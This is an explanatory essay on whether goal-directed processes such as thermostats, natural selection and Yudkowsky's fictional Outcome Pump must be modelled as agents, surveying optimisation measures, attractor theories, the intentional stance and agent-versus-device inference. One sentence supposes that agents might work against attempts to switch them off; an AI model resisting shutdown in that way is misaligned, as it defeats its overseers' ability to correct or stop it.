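# Whether goal-directed devices must be modelled as intelligent agents

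## The question and the Outcome Pump

A goal-directed device is a mechanism or process that reliably brings about one kind of result from many different starting points. A thermostat keeps a room near a set temperature. Natural selection produces organisms that fit their surroundings. A computer program compares thousands of aircraft wing designs and keeps the one with the least drag. People readily describe all of these in terms of purpose (the thermostat "wants" the room at twenty degrees). Writers on the subject disagree about whether such a device is an agent, which acts on beliefs in pursuit of goals, and whether explaining, predicting or guarding against it requires treating it as one.

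Much of the debate concerns a thought experiment from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). Yudkowsky writes about the risks of artificial intelligence, but the machine in his story is not an AI and has no mind.

### The burning building

A fire has trapped an elderly woman inside a building. Her child, who uses a wheelchair and cannot go in after her, has an Outcome Pump, a pocket device containing a time machine that resets time until a specified outcome occurs.

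The user specifies a request through the Pump's 3D scanners and pattern-matching software, because the Pump does not accept English. To identify the mother, the user holds up a photograph of her head and shoulders for the scanners to match, then extends the selection to everything physically continuous with her head, which takes in the rest of her body. The user then makes the chance of a reset decrease as her distance from the centre of the building increases.

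The user presses Enter, and the gas main under the building explodes. The blast throws the woman's shattered body high into the air, quickly increasing her distance from the centre of the building.

The Pump also has an Emergency Regret Button. Every request automatically includes a near-certain reset for any future in which the user presses it, so the button should rule out results that horrify the user. In this case, a burning beam kills the user before they can press it. Because the button goes unpressed, that future avoids the reset, just as it would if the user were content.

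Yudkowsky then supposes that the user patches the request so that the pump will almost certainly reset if the building's materials scatter over too large a volume. This rules out the explosion, but now the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The user could keep adding clauses (no crumbling walls, no waiting until the fire is out for a rescue worker to remove the body), but each would rule out only one bad outcome. In a note of May 2024, Yudkowsky insisted that his point was about how complex human values are, not what an AI could understand. Readers have also disputed whether such a machine would be at all likely to produce an explosion.

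Yudkowsky states twice that the Pump is not sentient, yet he oddly describes it as if it had something like a will. He calls it a genie, files it among the genies for which no wish is safe, and writes that it "took a different path through time" once the patch had blocked the first one. These words may be harmless shorthand, but they may also lead a reader to expect cunning from a mechanism that only repeats and stops.

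### How the reset works

In the simplest request, the user points the Pump's sensors at a coin, asks for heads, and flips it. If the coin lands tails, time returns to the moment before the flip and the coin is flipped again; if it lands heads, time continues. Nothing pushes the coin toward heads. The user sees a single flip that lands heads because, according to the physicists in the story, any future that contains a reset is inconsistent and so never happens. The repeated runs are therefore a way to calculate the odds, and nobody lives through the discarded ones.

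Requests can also come in degrees. The future function is the setting of the Pump that gives each outcome its probability of being reset. To find the resulting odds, take the chance that an outcome comes up in any one run and multiply it by the chance that it escapes a reset. If p(x) is the chance of outcome x in a single run and r(x) is its reset probability, then the chance that the user ends up with x is

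P(x) = p(x) × (1 − r(x)) ÷ S

where S is the sum of p × (1 − r) over all the possible outcomes. Dividing by S makes the final chances add up to one. In Yudkowsky's example the coin is fair, and the user sets the reset probability at 99% for heads and 1% for tails:

- heads: 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005
- tails: 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495

The sum is 0.5, so the chance of heads falls from 50% to 1% and the chance of tails rises from 50% to 99%.

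A graded setting of this kind shifts the original odds without erasing them. Yudkowsky imagines a machine that produces money, and a user who sets a reset probability of 99.999999% for $10 and 99.99999% for $100. The chances of escaping a reset are then one in a hundred million and one in ten million, so the Pump multiplies the odds of $100 against $10 by ten. If the machine, left alone, pays out $10 a thousand times as often as $100, the user is still a hundred times as likely to get $10, and would need a steeper setting to make $100 more likely. The same holds for the mother's distance from the building, and Yudkowsky doesn't specify in the story how steeply the reset probability changes with that distance.

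Yudkowsky also limits what the Pump can deliver by stipulating that when a request is too unlikely, the time machine suffers a mechanical failure before the outcome occurs. Some limit like this is hard to avoid. Suppose the device has a one-in-a-billion chance of breaking in any given run, and that a broken device cannot reset time. If the user requests a one-in-a-trillion event, the resets are a thousand times as likely to end because the device breaks as because the event occurs.

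### Terms and a measure

An optimisation process makes a specified kind of outcome much more likely than it would otherwise be. The Outcome Pump is one by design. An agent is a system said to act on beliefs in pursuit of goals, and the main positions differ on what more a system needs before that description is correct. Calling something a device describes what it does with its inputs, without mentioning beliefs or goals. The same object can be described in more than one of these ways. An engineer who traces the signals through a chess computer is describing a device, while an opponent who says it is trying to take her queen is describing an agent.

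"More likely than it would otherwise be" is a comparison with the base distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome, plan or output before any selection applies. For the coin, it is half heads and half tails. For the burning building, it covers everything that might happen over the next few minutes without a Pump. The woman might stay where she is or jump, a fire engine might arrive, a neighbour might run in, or the gas main might explode.

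Selection strength then measures how improbable the selected result was in the base distribution. Yudkowsky set out the idea in *Optimization* (2008) and returned to it some weeks later in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), under the name "optimization power". Rank the possible outcomes by how well they meet the target. Let p be the chance, in the base distribution, of a result at least as good as the one that occurred. The selection strength in bits is

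log2(1/p)

Forcing twenty fair coins to all land heads takes 20 bits, since the chance of it happening unaided is 1 in 2^20, or 1,048,576. Each extra bit halves that chance. The phrase "at least as good" matters when the result falls short of the best. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of reaching the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so p is a quarter and the strength is 2 bits.

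The measure also quantifies the Pump's limit. A device that breaks once in a billion runs has an even chance of fulfilling a request of about 30 bits, but it will almost always break first if the request is much larger.

The number depends heavily on the base distribution. If somebody has glued the twenty coins to the table heads up, the same row of heads represents no selection. Under the popular version of the definition, a 20-bit result would take about a million random tries to match. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) raises this difficulty against that version, since it is unclear what a random try is. The bits also do not measure intelligence. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky suggests measuring intelligence by dividing a system's optimisation power by the resources it uses, which is why he calls evolution stupid by human standards even though human engineers cannot yet build a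 butterfly.

### Three questions

The debate over goal-directed devices mixes three separate questions: whether the device is an agent, whether we must model it as one to predict it, and whether its danger depends on the answer.

The Outcome Pump has a target, its future function, and a different target would lead to different events. But it contains nothing that looks like a belief about fires or gas mains, and it never weighs one plan against another. Whether the Pump is an agent depends on which of these facts counts for more, and we need a theory of agency to decide that.

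Whether we must model the Pump as an agent depends on who is predicting its behaviour. Yudkowsky's example in *Measuring Optimization Power* is a coin that always comes up heads. Saying that the coin wants to land heads adds nothing to saying that it always does. With Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, a description in terms of goals helps with prediction, because an opponent can predict Deep Blue's victory far more easily than its moves. The Pump looks closer to the coin, because someone who knew the base distribution and the future function could compute the odds from the formula above without mentioning a wish. But nobody standing outside a burning building knows the base distribution, so nobody there could compute the odds this way.

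In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky points out that if a critic dismisses an AI as mechanical and "not really intelligent", and the AI then outputs a sequence of actions that wipes out humanity, the critic is still dead. The mother in the story also dies whether or not the Outcome Pump counts as an agent. A system can therefore do harm without qualifying as an agent. Agency might still matter, because agents might be dangerous in further ways, such as by working against attempts to switch them off. A designer who managed to leave agency out might then have made the system safer.

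The answers can differ. A landslide can kill people, but nobody attributes goals to it. Conversely, *Measuring Optimization Power* points out that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need to treat a human being as having goals, because it could follow the workings of the brain like the moving parts of a machine. The human being would presumably still be an agent.

### Four test cases

A good account of agency should give sensible results for simple systems as well as imaginary ones, and four cases are useful for checking this.

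A thermostat compares the reading at its sensor with a setting, and switches the heating on when the reading is too low and off when it is high enough. One part of it corresponds to a target, and turning the dial changes that target without changing the rest of the mechanism. It has almost nothing else, so a warm lamp beside the sensor will keep the heating off even when the room is cold.

A ball rolling into a valley comes to rest at the bottom wherever on the slopes it starts, even if something pushes it along the way. Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, counts the ball and the valley together as an "optimizing system", meaning a system that tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations towards a small set of target configurations, and keeps doing so when disturbed. The definition involves no separate agent that does the optimising. The ball is a weak example,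 as Flint acknowledges, because a barrier on the slope can stop it, whereas a robot tasked with getting the ball down could lift it over. The amount of selection attributed to gravity also depends on the base distribution. It is many bits if every resting place in the valley is counted as equally likely, but close to none if the base distribution already includes gravity.

Natural selection keeps some chance variations and loses others, without foresight, and over a few billion years it has produced rabbits. It can also produce results as unwelcome as the exploding building. Yudkowsky recounts in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* that some early biologists expected group selection for small populations to make animals restrain their breeding. The biologists had thought only of solutions they would have used themselves, and when experimenters imposed this kind of selection in the laboratory,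 the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females.

The Outcome Pump can select among outcomes far more strongly than a thermostat or a ball, yet apart from the time machine it has hardly any working parts. This makes it a sharp test of the claim that power over outcomes requires a mind. It is also the only one of the four devices that nobody could build, so conclusions about it may not apply to machines that work by ordinary means.

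### The main positions

On one view, the basic notion is a process that drives the world towards a narrow range of results, and agents are only one kind of thing that does this. On a second view, associated mainly with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, agency is a way of describing a system, and a thing counts as an agent to the extent that we predict it well by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Dennett calls this method the intentional stance. On a third view, which conflicts with both, agency is a fact about how a system works inside, so a system whose behaviour looks purposeful may lack it.

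Some writers also hold that no real system can succeed reliably across a wide range of circumstances unless it has a world model, meaning information it can use to predict the results of its actions, and a way to search those actions for a good one. If they are right, no real device can be both mindless and very capable, and the Outcome Pump is both only because its time machine takes the place of prediction.

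## The view that outcomes come first and agents second

In 2021 Yudkowsky debated Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, about how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe. After the transcript appeared, a reader distinguished outcome pumps from consequentialists. The reader used "outcome pump" for anything that an outside observer would judge effective at bringing about some outcome, and "consequentialist" for a system that itself predicts what its actions would lead to and chooses the ones whose results it ranks highest. The reader took Yudkowsky to be claiming that an outcome pump has to be a consequentialist inside, and offered fires and black holes as apparent exceptions.

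Yudkowsky asked the reader to forget about consequentialists for now and to talk only about "powerful outcome pumps", leaving the question of how they work for later. "Understand the work before understanding the engines," he wrote. The term "outcome pump" recalls the time machine in his story, but here it covers anything that reliably produces a result.

### The case for starting with the work

Yudkowsky wants to measure outcomes the way physicists measure work, before considering what produces them. Work is the energy that a force transfers when it moves something. Lifting a 100-kilogram crate by one metre takes about 980 joules, whether a horse, a steam engine or an electric motor lifts it, so an engineer can say how big the job is before choosing an engine. Similarly, getting twenty scattered coins to all show heads takes 20 bits of selection, whether a person turns them over by hand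 or an Outcome Pump resets time until they land that way.

An account that starts from the result can cover processes whose internal workings have nothing in common. Yudkowsky treats natural selection and human intelligence as two cases of the same thing because both hit very small targets in a very large space of possibilities. Randomly rearranging a car's parts would almost never produce something that travels. The car is therefore very improbable relative to the aim of travelling, whoever or whatever made it.

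An observer may even detect optimisation without knowing its goal. Yudkowsky imagines landing on another planet and finding a machine with superconducting cables and dozens of meshing gears. Most randomly shaped gears would jam or fly apart, so the visitor could conclude that something had selected these, while having no idea what the machine does or what its makers were like.

This view matters to Yudkowsky because of its implications for safety. If a hazard comes with the work itself, replacing one engine with another won't remove it. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* locates the difficulty in the search for powerful plans rather than in the AI that acts on them. People often object that a human once did comparable work and nothing terrible happened. Yudkowsky answers that the human case is the one that needs a special explanation. We would have to look at the human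 engine and its circumstances to see why it went well, and we shouldn't expect a different engine to share those features.

With that answer, Yudkowsky shifts the burden of proof without fully justifying the shift. Physicists can ignore how a particular engine works because conservation of energy applies to every engine. Yudkowsky offers no comparable law for outcomes, so he still has to show which hazards follow from the work alone.

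The reader also asked what an outcome pump narrows down. The world only goes one way, so the possibilities that a process rules out must exist in somebody's model, either the observer's or the system's own. Another participant compared this to entropy, a measure of disorder. A gas has one exact arrangement of molecules at any moment, yet physicists usefully describe its entropy by considering all the arrangements that would look the same to them. On this view, the base distribution belongs to whoever is describing the process, and the process doesn't need a model.

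### Flint's optimising systems

*The ground of optimization* ties those possibilities to something an experimenter could check by starting the system in many different states, disturbing it on the way, and seeing where it ends up. An optimising system's target states must be few compared with its basin of attraction, the range of starting states from which it still reaches them. The system must also be physically closed, meaning that its description includes both whatever does the work and whatever it works on.

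Flint's first example is a short computer program that finds the square root of two. It starts from a guess of 1, works out which direction would bring the guess's square closer to 2, takes a small step that way, and repeats. If somebody overwrites the guess while the program is running, the next steps correct the change and the program still arrives at 1.414. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. (Flint counts every number the variable can hold as part of the basin, which is too generous. With the step size in the published code, a guess of −1 leads to minus the square root of two, and a guess much above 22 makes each step overshoot further than the last.)

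A team of builders fits the same description. Flint imagines sealing them in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint for a house. If somebody removes a wall at night, the builders replace it the next day, and the chamber still ends up containing the house. The definition covers both the program and the builders, although only the builders have beliefs.

It also excludes satellites, billiard tables and bottle caps. A nudged satellite settles into a new orbit and has no tendency to return to the old one. Moving one billiard ball while the others are bouncing changes where they all come to rest. A bottle cap, which Daniel Filan had raised as a problem for some definitions of optimisation, keeps water molecules inside a bottle. But it only preserves a state that already holds, and a molecule that has got outside doesn't come back.

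The tree is Flint's best evidence that optimisation doesn't require a separate optimiser. A tree grows towards its full size from a seed or a sapling, and it may sprout a new trunk if somebody cuts it down at the base. It can't be divided into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. Flint compares looking for the part responsible to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. DNA isn't a separate optimiser, because it does nothing without the rest of the cell, and damaging it in a few cells hardly affects the tree's growth. Natural selection explains how trees came to exist, but it doesn't drive the growth of a particular tree.

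Flint looks for a tendency to correct deviations, which is a different test from Yudkowsky's measure in bits. Winning a lottery is both desirable and very improbable, so the bits are high if we look only at the result. But a different draw would have produced a different winner, and nothing would have corrected it.

### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Flint compares optimising systems by three properties, and adding a robot to the ball in the valley changes all three. One is robustness, the range of disturbances that a system can absorb. Because the robot widens that range, Flint treats optimisation as a matter of degree and places the ball alone near the bottom of the scale.

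Duality is how far we can separate the thing doing the optimising from the thing it acts on. The robot is easy to separate from the ball, but the tree can't be divided this way at all. A clear division brings a new weakness, because cutting one wire or changing one bit of memory may disable the robot. It is hard to think of a change that small that would stop a ball from rolling downhill.

Retargetability is how easily a small change can point the system at a different goal while the rest of the mechanism stays the same. Reversing a sign in the robot's code could make it carry the ball to the highest point of the valley instead of the lowest, and it would still get round obstacles just as well. No tiny change to the ball or the valley would do this. The tree is somewhere in between, since changing the shape of its leaves would mean editing the genes in all its cells. Flint suggests that retargetability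 may be close to what people mean by an agent.

### Goals as attractors

Flint's definition is closely related to the idea of an attractor, from the mathematics of systems that change over time. An attractor is a state, or set of states, that a system settles into and then stays in. Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, uses this idea to explain how goals can exist in a world of ordinary causes. A goal seems to lie in the future and yet to influence the present. If a goal is an attractor, the future doesn't have to influence the present, because the system's present state and the laws governing it are enough to bring it back on course. Heylighen argues that the traditional signs of purpose follow from this, including equifinality (reaching the same end from different beginnings) and persistence in the face of obstacles.

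He adds a restriction that Flint does not. The attractor must be far from equilibrium, which roughly means that the system needs a continuing energy supply to stay there. A living body holds its temperature and chemistry steady only while it takes in food and oxygen. *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* (2014) points out that the body's only true equilibrium is death. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness*, which Heylighen co-wrote, the restriction matters because a stable system returns to rest without effort, whereas a goal-directed system has to intervene to hold a state it would otherwise lose. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (2014) gives another reason. The only desire we could ascribe to a system at equilibrium is to stay as it is, and that predicts very little.

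The restriction is meant to solve an old problem. A marble in a bowl returns to the bottom from any side, so it passes the usual tests for having a goal, although almost nobody thinks it has one. The philosopher Mark Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. He quotes an earlier philosopher, Ernest Nagel, who admitted that the concept of goal-directedness would be "superfluous" if it covered nearly all processes.

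Nagel tried to exclude the marble by requiring at least two independent variables to govern the system. Bedau answers with a pendulum hung from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature. Two independent variables govern this pendulum, but it is no more goal-directed than an ordinary one. Requiring two independent forces that restore the system to its goal would include the kidneys and muscles, which together keep the water content of a mammal's blood near 90%, but it would also include a steel pendulum with a magnet under it. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated as well would exclude the magnetic pendulum, but also the kidneys and muscles, which respond separately to the blood. Bedau concludes that no purely descriptive condition will work and that an account of goals has to mention what is good for something.

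Heylighen's restriction handles these cases better than Nagel's conditions do. All the pendulums come to rest without needing a supply of energy, whereas the kidneys and muscles stop working without one. The restriction also excludes the marble. But it seems to admit a candle flame, which needs a continuing supply of energy too and recovers its shape after a puff of air.

### Patterns that avoid obstacles

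A simulation called Lenia raises the opposite worry, that the restriction excludes too much. Lenia is a grid of cells, each with a value between 0 and 1. At every step a cell takes a weighted average, U, of the values around it, and a fixed growth rule, G, turns that average into a rise or a fall:

new value = old value + Δt × G(U)

Here Δt is the step size, and the program keeps the result between 0 and 1. Under some versions of the rule, certain starting arrangements settle into patterns that move across the grid and keep their shape.

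In *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026) chose four of these patterns and blanked out regions of the grid around them. Cells near a blank region averaged over only what remained visible. The researchers tried ten layouts, started each pattern at the centre facing each of 360 directions, and ran the simulation for 2,000 steps. Three of the patterns tended to turn away from the blank regions or move along their edges, although the rules contain no instruction to avoid anything. The fourth generally died when it met a blank region.

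To find out why, Cool and colleagues placed a blank square of three by three cells at every active point of each pattern, one point at a time. Patterns turned left when disturbed on the right side and right when disturbed on the left. The places that produced the sharpest turns lay beside places where the same disturbance destroyed the pattern or changed it into something else. Sharp turns also occurred only when the pattern became badly distorted and recovered slowly.

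According to the researchers, the attractor fixes a pattern's shape but not its heading. A pattern that nearly breaks up can recover its shape facing another way, and in three of the four cases the new heading usually takes it away from the obstacle. The fourth pattern can also change its heading, but a blank region at its front edge generally destroys it before it can turn. The researchers stress that turning away from the obstacle rather than towards it is a property of these patterns that could have been otherwise.

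Lenia has no variable for energy, so Heylighen's restriction excludes these patterns. Cool and colleagues think this is a mistake and would prefer a single scale, running from the marble in the bowl to human beings, based on the geometry of each system's attractors. Their experiment gives a reason to doubt the restriction but can't settle the matter. Heylighen excludes the marble because it lacks "what we would intuitively see as goal-directedness", and someone could judge that a pattern on a grid lacks it too. The experiment also tested only four patterns and one type of disturbance, and the researchers cannot yet predict from a set of rules whether a pattern will avoid obstacles.

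The experiment does support the outcome-first view in another way. The dynamics that restore a pattern's shape are enough to explain why it swerves, though someone watching might well suppose that it had foreseen the danger. *A Matter of Time* (2026) makes the general point that a system can be robust, adaptive and self-maintaining while mainly restoring itself, without anticipating anything.

### Fires, black holes and retargeting

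The reader's exceptions are still a problem. A fire in a dry warehouse can start in any corner and still burn everything, and a bucket of water on one flame barely delays it. If the warehouse holds a hundred crates, each either burnt or intact, "all burnt" is one of 2^100 possible patterns. A black hole pulls in whatever comes close enough, from any direction. The reader was content to call both the fire and the black hole outcome pumps.

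Flint could perhaps exclude the fire by requiring the target to be small. The universe drifts towards maximum disorder, but Flint says it barely counts as an optimising system because disordered arrangements make up nearly all the possible ones. Ash and smoke can likewise take far more arrangements than a stack of crates. But this argument also excludes the ball, which comes to rest by warming the ground slightly. If we count all the ways the ground's atoms could share that heat, the final arrangements outnumber the initial ones.

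So whether a target is small depends on what we count. The billiard table, which Flint excludes, would qualify if the target were any arrangement in which no ball is moving. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) similarly concludes that the same physical system may or may not show goal-directed behaviour, depending on what we define as the agent.

If the concept covers fires, Nagel's worry applies again. A critical review published with *The ground of optimization* presents a practical version of it. The reviewer argues that a theory of dangerous optimisation based on Flint's definition would have to include pandemics and runaway global warming, which need quite different remedies from dangerous AI. The reviewer also thinks the definition leaves out learning, because an agent can steer many different worlds towards its goal without knowing in advance which one it is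 in, whereas an attractor belongs to one set of dynamics.

The reader's answer was that fires and black holes are "highly non-retargetable". This is a good answer because it explains what we gain by speaking of a goal. If a robot can get a ball past obstacles to the valley floor, it can probably get one up to the ridge too, so its success at one task is evidence that it could do another. A fire's success at burning crates is no evidence of what else it could do, so saying that its goal is to burn the crates adds nothing to the prediction that they will burn.

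But whether a device can be retargeted depends largely on how it is built. We can test for this from outside by changing a setting and observing the result, though we need to know that the setting exists. A defender of the outcome-first view can still put the study of results first, but it is harder to maintain that nearly every key concept is already present in the results, because retargetability is what separates a robot from a fire.

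The same reader also doubted the history behind Yudkowsky's slogan, while admitting to not knowing it well. The concept of work may have grown out of many people thinking about particular engines, and only later become independent of them. Sadi Carnot's case supports this. He studied steam engines, and in 1824 he published an argument that the work any heat engine can extract is limited, whatever substance it uses. His result fits Yudkowsky's emphasis on work in general, but he reached it by studying engines. Yudkowsky's order may suit a science better once its laws are known than while people are still looking for them.

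### The four test cases

On this view the thermostat, together with its heater and room, is a modest optimising system. It brings the room back to the set temperature after someone opens a window, and turning the dial changes its target. It also passes Heylighen's test, because keeping a room warm in winter takes a supply of energy. *The Origins of Goal-Directedness*, from his research group CLEA, lists thermostats among the systems that achieve goals. *A Matter of Time* is stricter and resists reducing goal-directedness to a target imposed from outside by a designer. But the source of the target doesn't matter if we are asking only what a process achieves.

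Among the view's supporters, Flint includes the ball as a weak case and Heylighen leaves it out. Nobody can easily retarget the ball, and we can already predict where it will go from the slope of the ground.

Yudkowsky counts natural selection as an optimisation process, but it fits Flint's definition less neatly. It has no fixed set of target states, because what survives depends on the surroundings, and organisms keep changing one another's surroundings. However, it is fairly retargetable. A breeder who starts selecting the calmest dogs instead of the fastest will get a different kind of dog, while variation and inheritance work as before.

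The Outcome Pump is the clearest case of the four. Changing its future function changes its target but not its mechanism, and if something disturbs the course of events, the Pump will probably reset that future too. Someone who takes the outcome-first view can describe this without deciding whether the Pump is an agent.

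## The view that agency is a way of describing a system

On the view associated with Dennett, whether a system is an agent depends on how well somebody can predict it by ascribing beliefs and goals to it. This criterion is enough to determine whether the Outcome Pump is an agent.

### McCarthy's thermostat and Dennett's Martians

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, applies the idea to very simple machines in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He ascribes three possible beliefs to a basic thermostat: the room is too cold, the room is too hot, and the room is OK. Each belief corresponds to a physical state of the thermostat. He also ascribes one goal to it, that the room should be OK. He ascribes nothing more, so on his account the thermostat has no opinion about whether the heating is on and doesn't believe that it has beliefs.

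McCarthy held that ascribing mental qualities to a machine is legitimate when it gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps somebody understand or repair the machine. He thought ascribing beliefs to a thermostat was legitimate but unnecessary, since we can easily understand thermostats without doing so. Such ascriptions become useful for systems whose structure we do not fully know.

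In "True Believers" (1981), Dennett goes further and claims that there is nothing more to having beliefs than being predictable in this way. To take the intentional stance towards a system, we assume that it is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. We could instead take the physical stance and predict from its materials and physical laws, or take the design stance and predict from what somebody built it to do.

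Dennett saw that this view might count too many things as agents. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. We would correctly predict that it won't move, but we could already predict that without mentioning beliefs, so the intentional stance gains us nothing.

He also denied that the stance is just a convenient fiction. He imagined Martians who could predict everything people do from physics alone. Watching a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors, they could foresee every finger movement and vibration of the vocal cords. But if they didn't see the broker as somebody buying shares, they would miss that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market. Dennett considered this pattern objective, in that it exists whether or not an observer chooses to look for it. In *Real Patterns* (1991) he connected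 this with compression, arguing that a pattern exists in some data if the data can be described more briefly than by listing it item by item.

### Agents and devices as competing predictions

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between stances into a calculation. They consider a system that receives an input and produces an output at each step. A device description is a rule that gives the next output, or the probability of each possible output, from past inputs and outputs. An agent description gives a goal and assumes the system usually takes the best available action to reach it.

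Each family contains many candidate descriptions, and each candidate has a prior weight, meaning how plausible it is before anybody sees the system act. To find how well a family predicts, Orseau and colleagues take the probability that each candidate gave to the observed actions and average these using the weights. If D is the result for devices and A the result for agents, and both families start with a probability of one half, Bayes' rule gives

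P(agent | actions) = A ÷ (A + D)

They tested this in a grid world, where a triangle moves up, down, left or right among walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta). A device reacts only to the kind of cell in front of it and to its own last move. There are six kinds of cell and four moves, so a device faces 24 possible situations, and there are 4^24 (about 280 trillion) fixed rules for handling them. An agent has only four possible goals, one for reaching each balloon. Both families allow for errors.

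A small case can be worked by hand. Suppose the triangle has just moved right in an open corridor. It then takes five more steps right, towards the magenta balloon, but does not reach it. The other three balloons are behind the triangle.

In the device family, each of the four moves starts with a probability of 1/4. Each step to the right in this situation makes another one more probable, so the five steps have probabilities of 1/4, 2/5, 3/6, 4/7 and 5/8. Their product is D = 1/56.

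For the magenta goal, the agent family starts by giving an even chance that the triangle takes the best step, and becomes more confident each time it does. The probabilities are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6, which multiply to 1/6. Magenta is one of four equally weighted goals, so its contribution to A is 1/6 × 1/4 = 1/24. The other goals contribute almost nothing, because every step took the triangle away from them. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore

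(1/24) ÷ (1/24 + 1/56) = 0.7

This probability depends on how many goals we allowed. If the corridor had twenty balloons, nineteen of them behind the triangle, the magenta goal would have a weight of only 1/20, and the probability would fall to about a third, even though the triangle's movement would be the same.

Orseau and colleagues report their own results as the negative natural logarithm of each family's likelihood, so a lower score is better. A difference of g between the two scores means odds of e^g to one in favour of the family with the lower score.

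| What the triangle did | Device cost | Agent cost | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Headed for one balloon, then switched to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
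| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

(For the wall-follower, the published posterior implies a difference of 17.24, not the 25.46 that these costs give. The device description wins by a factor of many millions either way.)

The detour to the blue balloon still counts as an agent's behaviour because the balloon is hard to reach, and a wandering device would be unlikely to get there. The system that switched balloons looks like an agent only if the agent family allows goals to change. Otherwise, the penalty for describing it as an agent rises to 92.14, and the device description fits better.

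For the random walk, the difference is 2.47, so the odds are about 12 to 1 and the probability of a device is 0.92. But assigning probability 1/4 to each of the four moves would give a loss of 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, which is lower than the loss for either family. The high probability therefore means only that the device description fit less badly than the other.

The method also applies to systems that don't plan. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, included a network that could play at a high level without searching ahead. Orseau and colleagues point out that a mechanical description of this network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short.

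They also consider replacing the small families with every rule a computer could follow, giving shorter programs more weight. But any agent can then be rewritten as a device by adding a general program that works out the best action for a given goal, so the device description is never longer than the agent description by more than the length of that program. One remedy is to penalise computing time as well as length, since working out the best action can be slow. The verdict then depends partly on the observer's resources, which Dennett might welcome, because the Martians differ from us mainly in how much they can compute.

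### Goals that fit any behaviour

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, cast doubt on whether behaviour can distinguish agents from devices. They describe a system only by how it would respond to any sequence of inputs. They pair it with an imagined environment that contains a success signal, which the system may not be able to observe. If no other behaviour would be more likely to produce at least one success there, we can, without contradiction, treat the system as believing it is in that environment and wanting success there.

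Every system has at least one such interpretation, because any behaviour is optimal in an environment where nothing the system does affects its chance of success. That interpretation can't be used to predict anything, so McGregor and colleagues also ask when a goal and a set of beliefs make exactly one behaviour optimal. They prove that this is possible for all deterministic systems and no others. For a deterministic system, we can imagine an environment in which the first departure from its actual behaviour makes success impossible. Random behaviour can't be the only optimal behaviour, because whenever it is optimal, so are the deterministic behaviours it mixes.

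They call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for attempts to detect agents from behaviour, and cite *Agents and Devices* as one such attempt. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) repeat the doubt in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, which contains the proofs. The theorem leaves the grid-world results intact, but it shows that the separation between agents and devices came partly from the choice of allowed goals. Orseau and colleagues allowed four, and "make exactly these moves or lose everything" wasn't one of them.

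A goal can single out random behaviour when we compare only systems with certain limits, such as having no memory. In a puzzle known as the absent-minded driver, a driver wants to take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether they have already passed the first. A driver who always turns leaves too early, and one who never turns misses both exits, so the driver does best by turning at random.

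McGregor and colleagues also work out how the ascribed beliefs should change over time. Suppose a system has a 0.9 probability of succeeding at its first step. If it succeeds, it moves to place X, and otherwise it moves to place Y. It can't tell the two places apart, and to succeed after that it must take action A in X but action B in Y. A neutral observer would think the system is probably in X. But a system that cares only about succeeding at least once should choose B, because if it is in X it has already succeeded. It acts as if it had updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule on the assumption that it has not yet succeeded. The beliefs that best fit a system's behaviour can therefore differ from those a neutral observer would form from the same evidence.

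Their framework can't yet rank one interpretation above another. They admit that the framework omits Dennett's point that the intentional stance is far more productive for some systems than for others, and they suspect the answer lies in limits on what a system can compute.

### Beliefs that match the machinery

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, constrain the interpretation by looking inside the system. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard mathematical problem in which a decision-maker gets imperfect signals about a hidden state and tries to collect as much reward as possible. Biehl and Virgo assume that we already know the system's physical workings and ask whether these are consistent with beliefs and a goal, rather than whether an agent description predicts better than a physical one.

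An interpretation assigns each internal state of the machine a belief, meaning a set of probabilities for the hidden state. Whenever an input moves the machine to a new internal state, the new belief must be the one that Bayes' rule gives from the old belief and the input. The machine's output must also be the best action for the belief assigned to its current internal state.

Their example is a machine whose internal state is a single number, m, between 0 and 1. They interpret m as the probability that a hidden variable is in state 1 and not state 2. Suppose m is 0, so the machine is certain of state 2. In the matching problem, the variable now has an even chance of moving to state 1, and signal 1 appears with probability 1/5 in state 1 and 3/5 in state 2. If signal 1 arrives, Bayes' rule gives

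(1/2 × 1/5) ÷ (1/2 × 1/5 + 1/2 × 3/5) = 1/4

The machine's update rule does move m from 0 to 0.25. The output rule also passes, because it switches from one action to the other when m reaches 0.1188, the value at which the best action changes.

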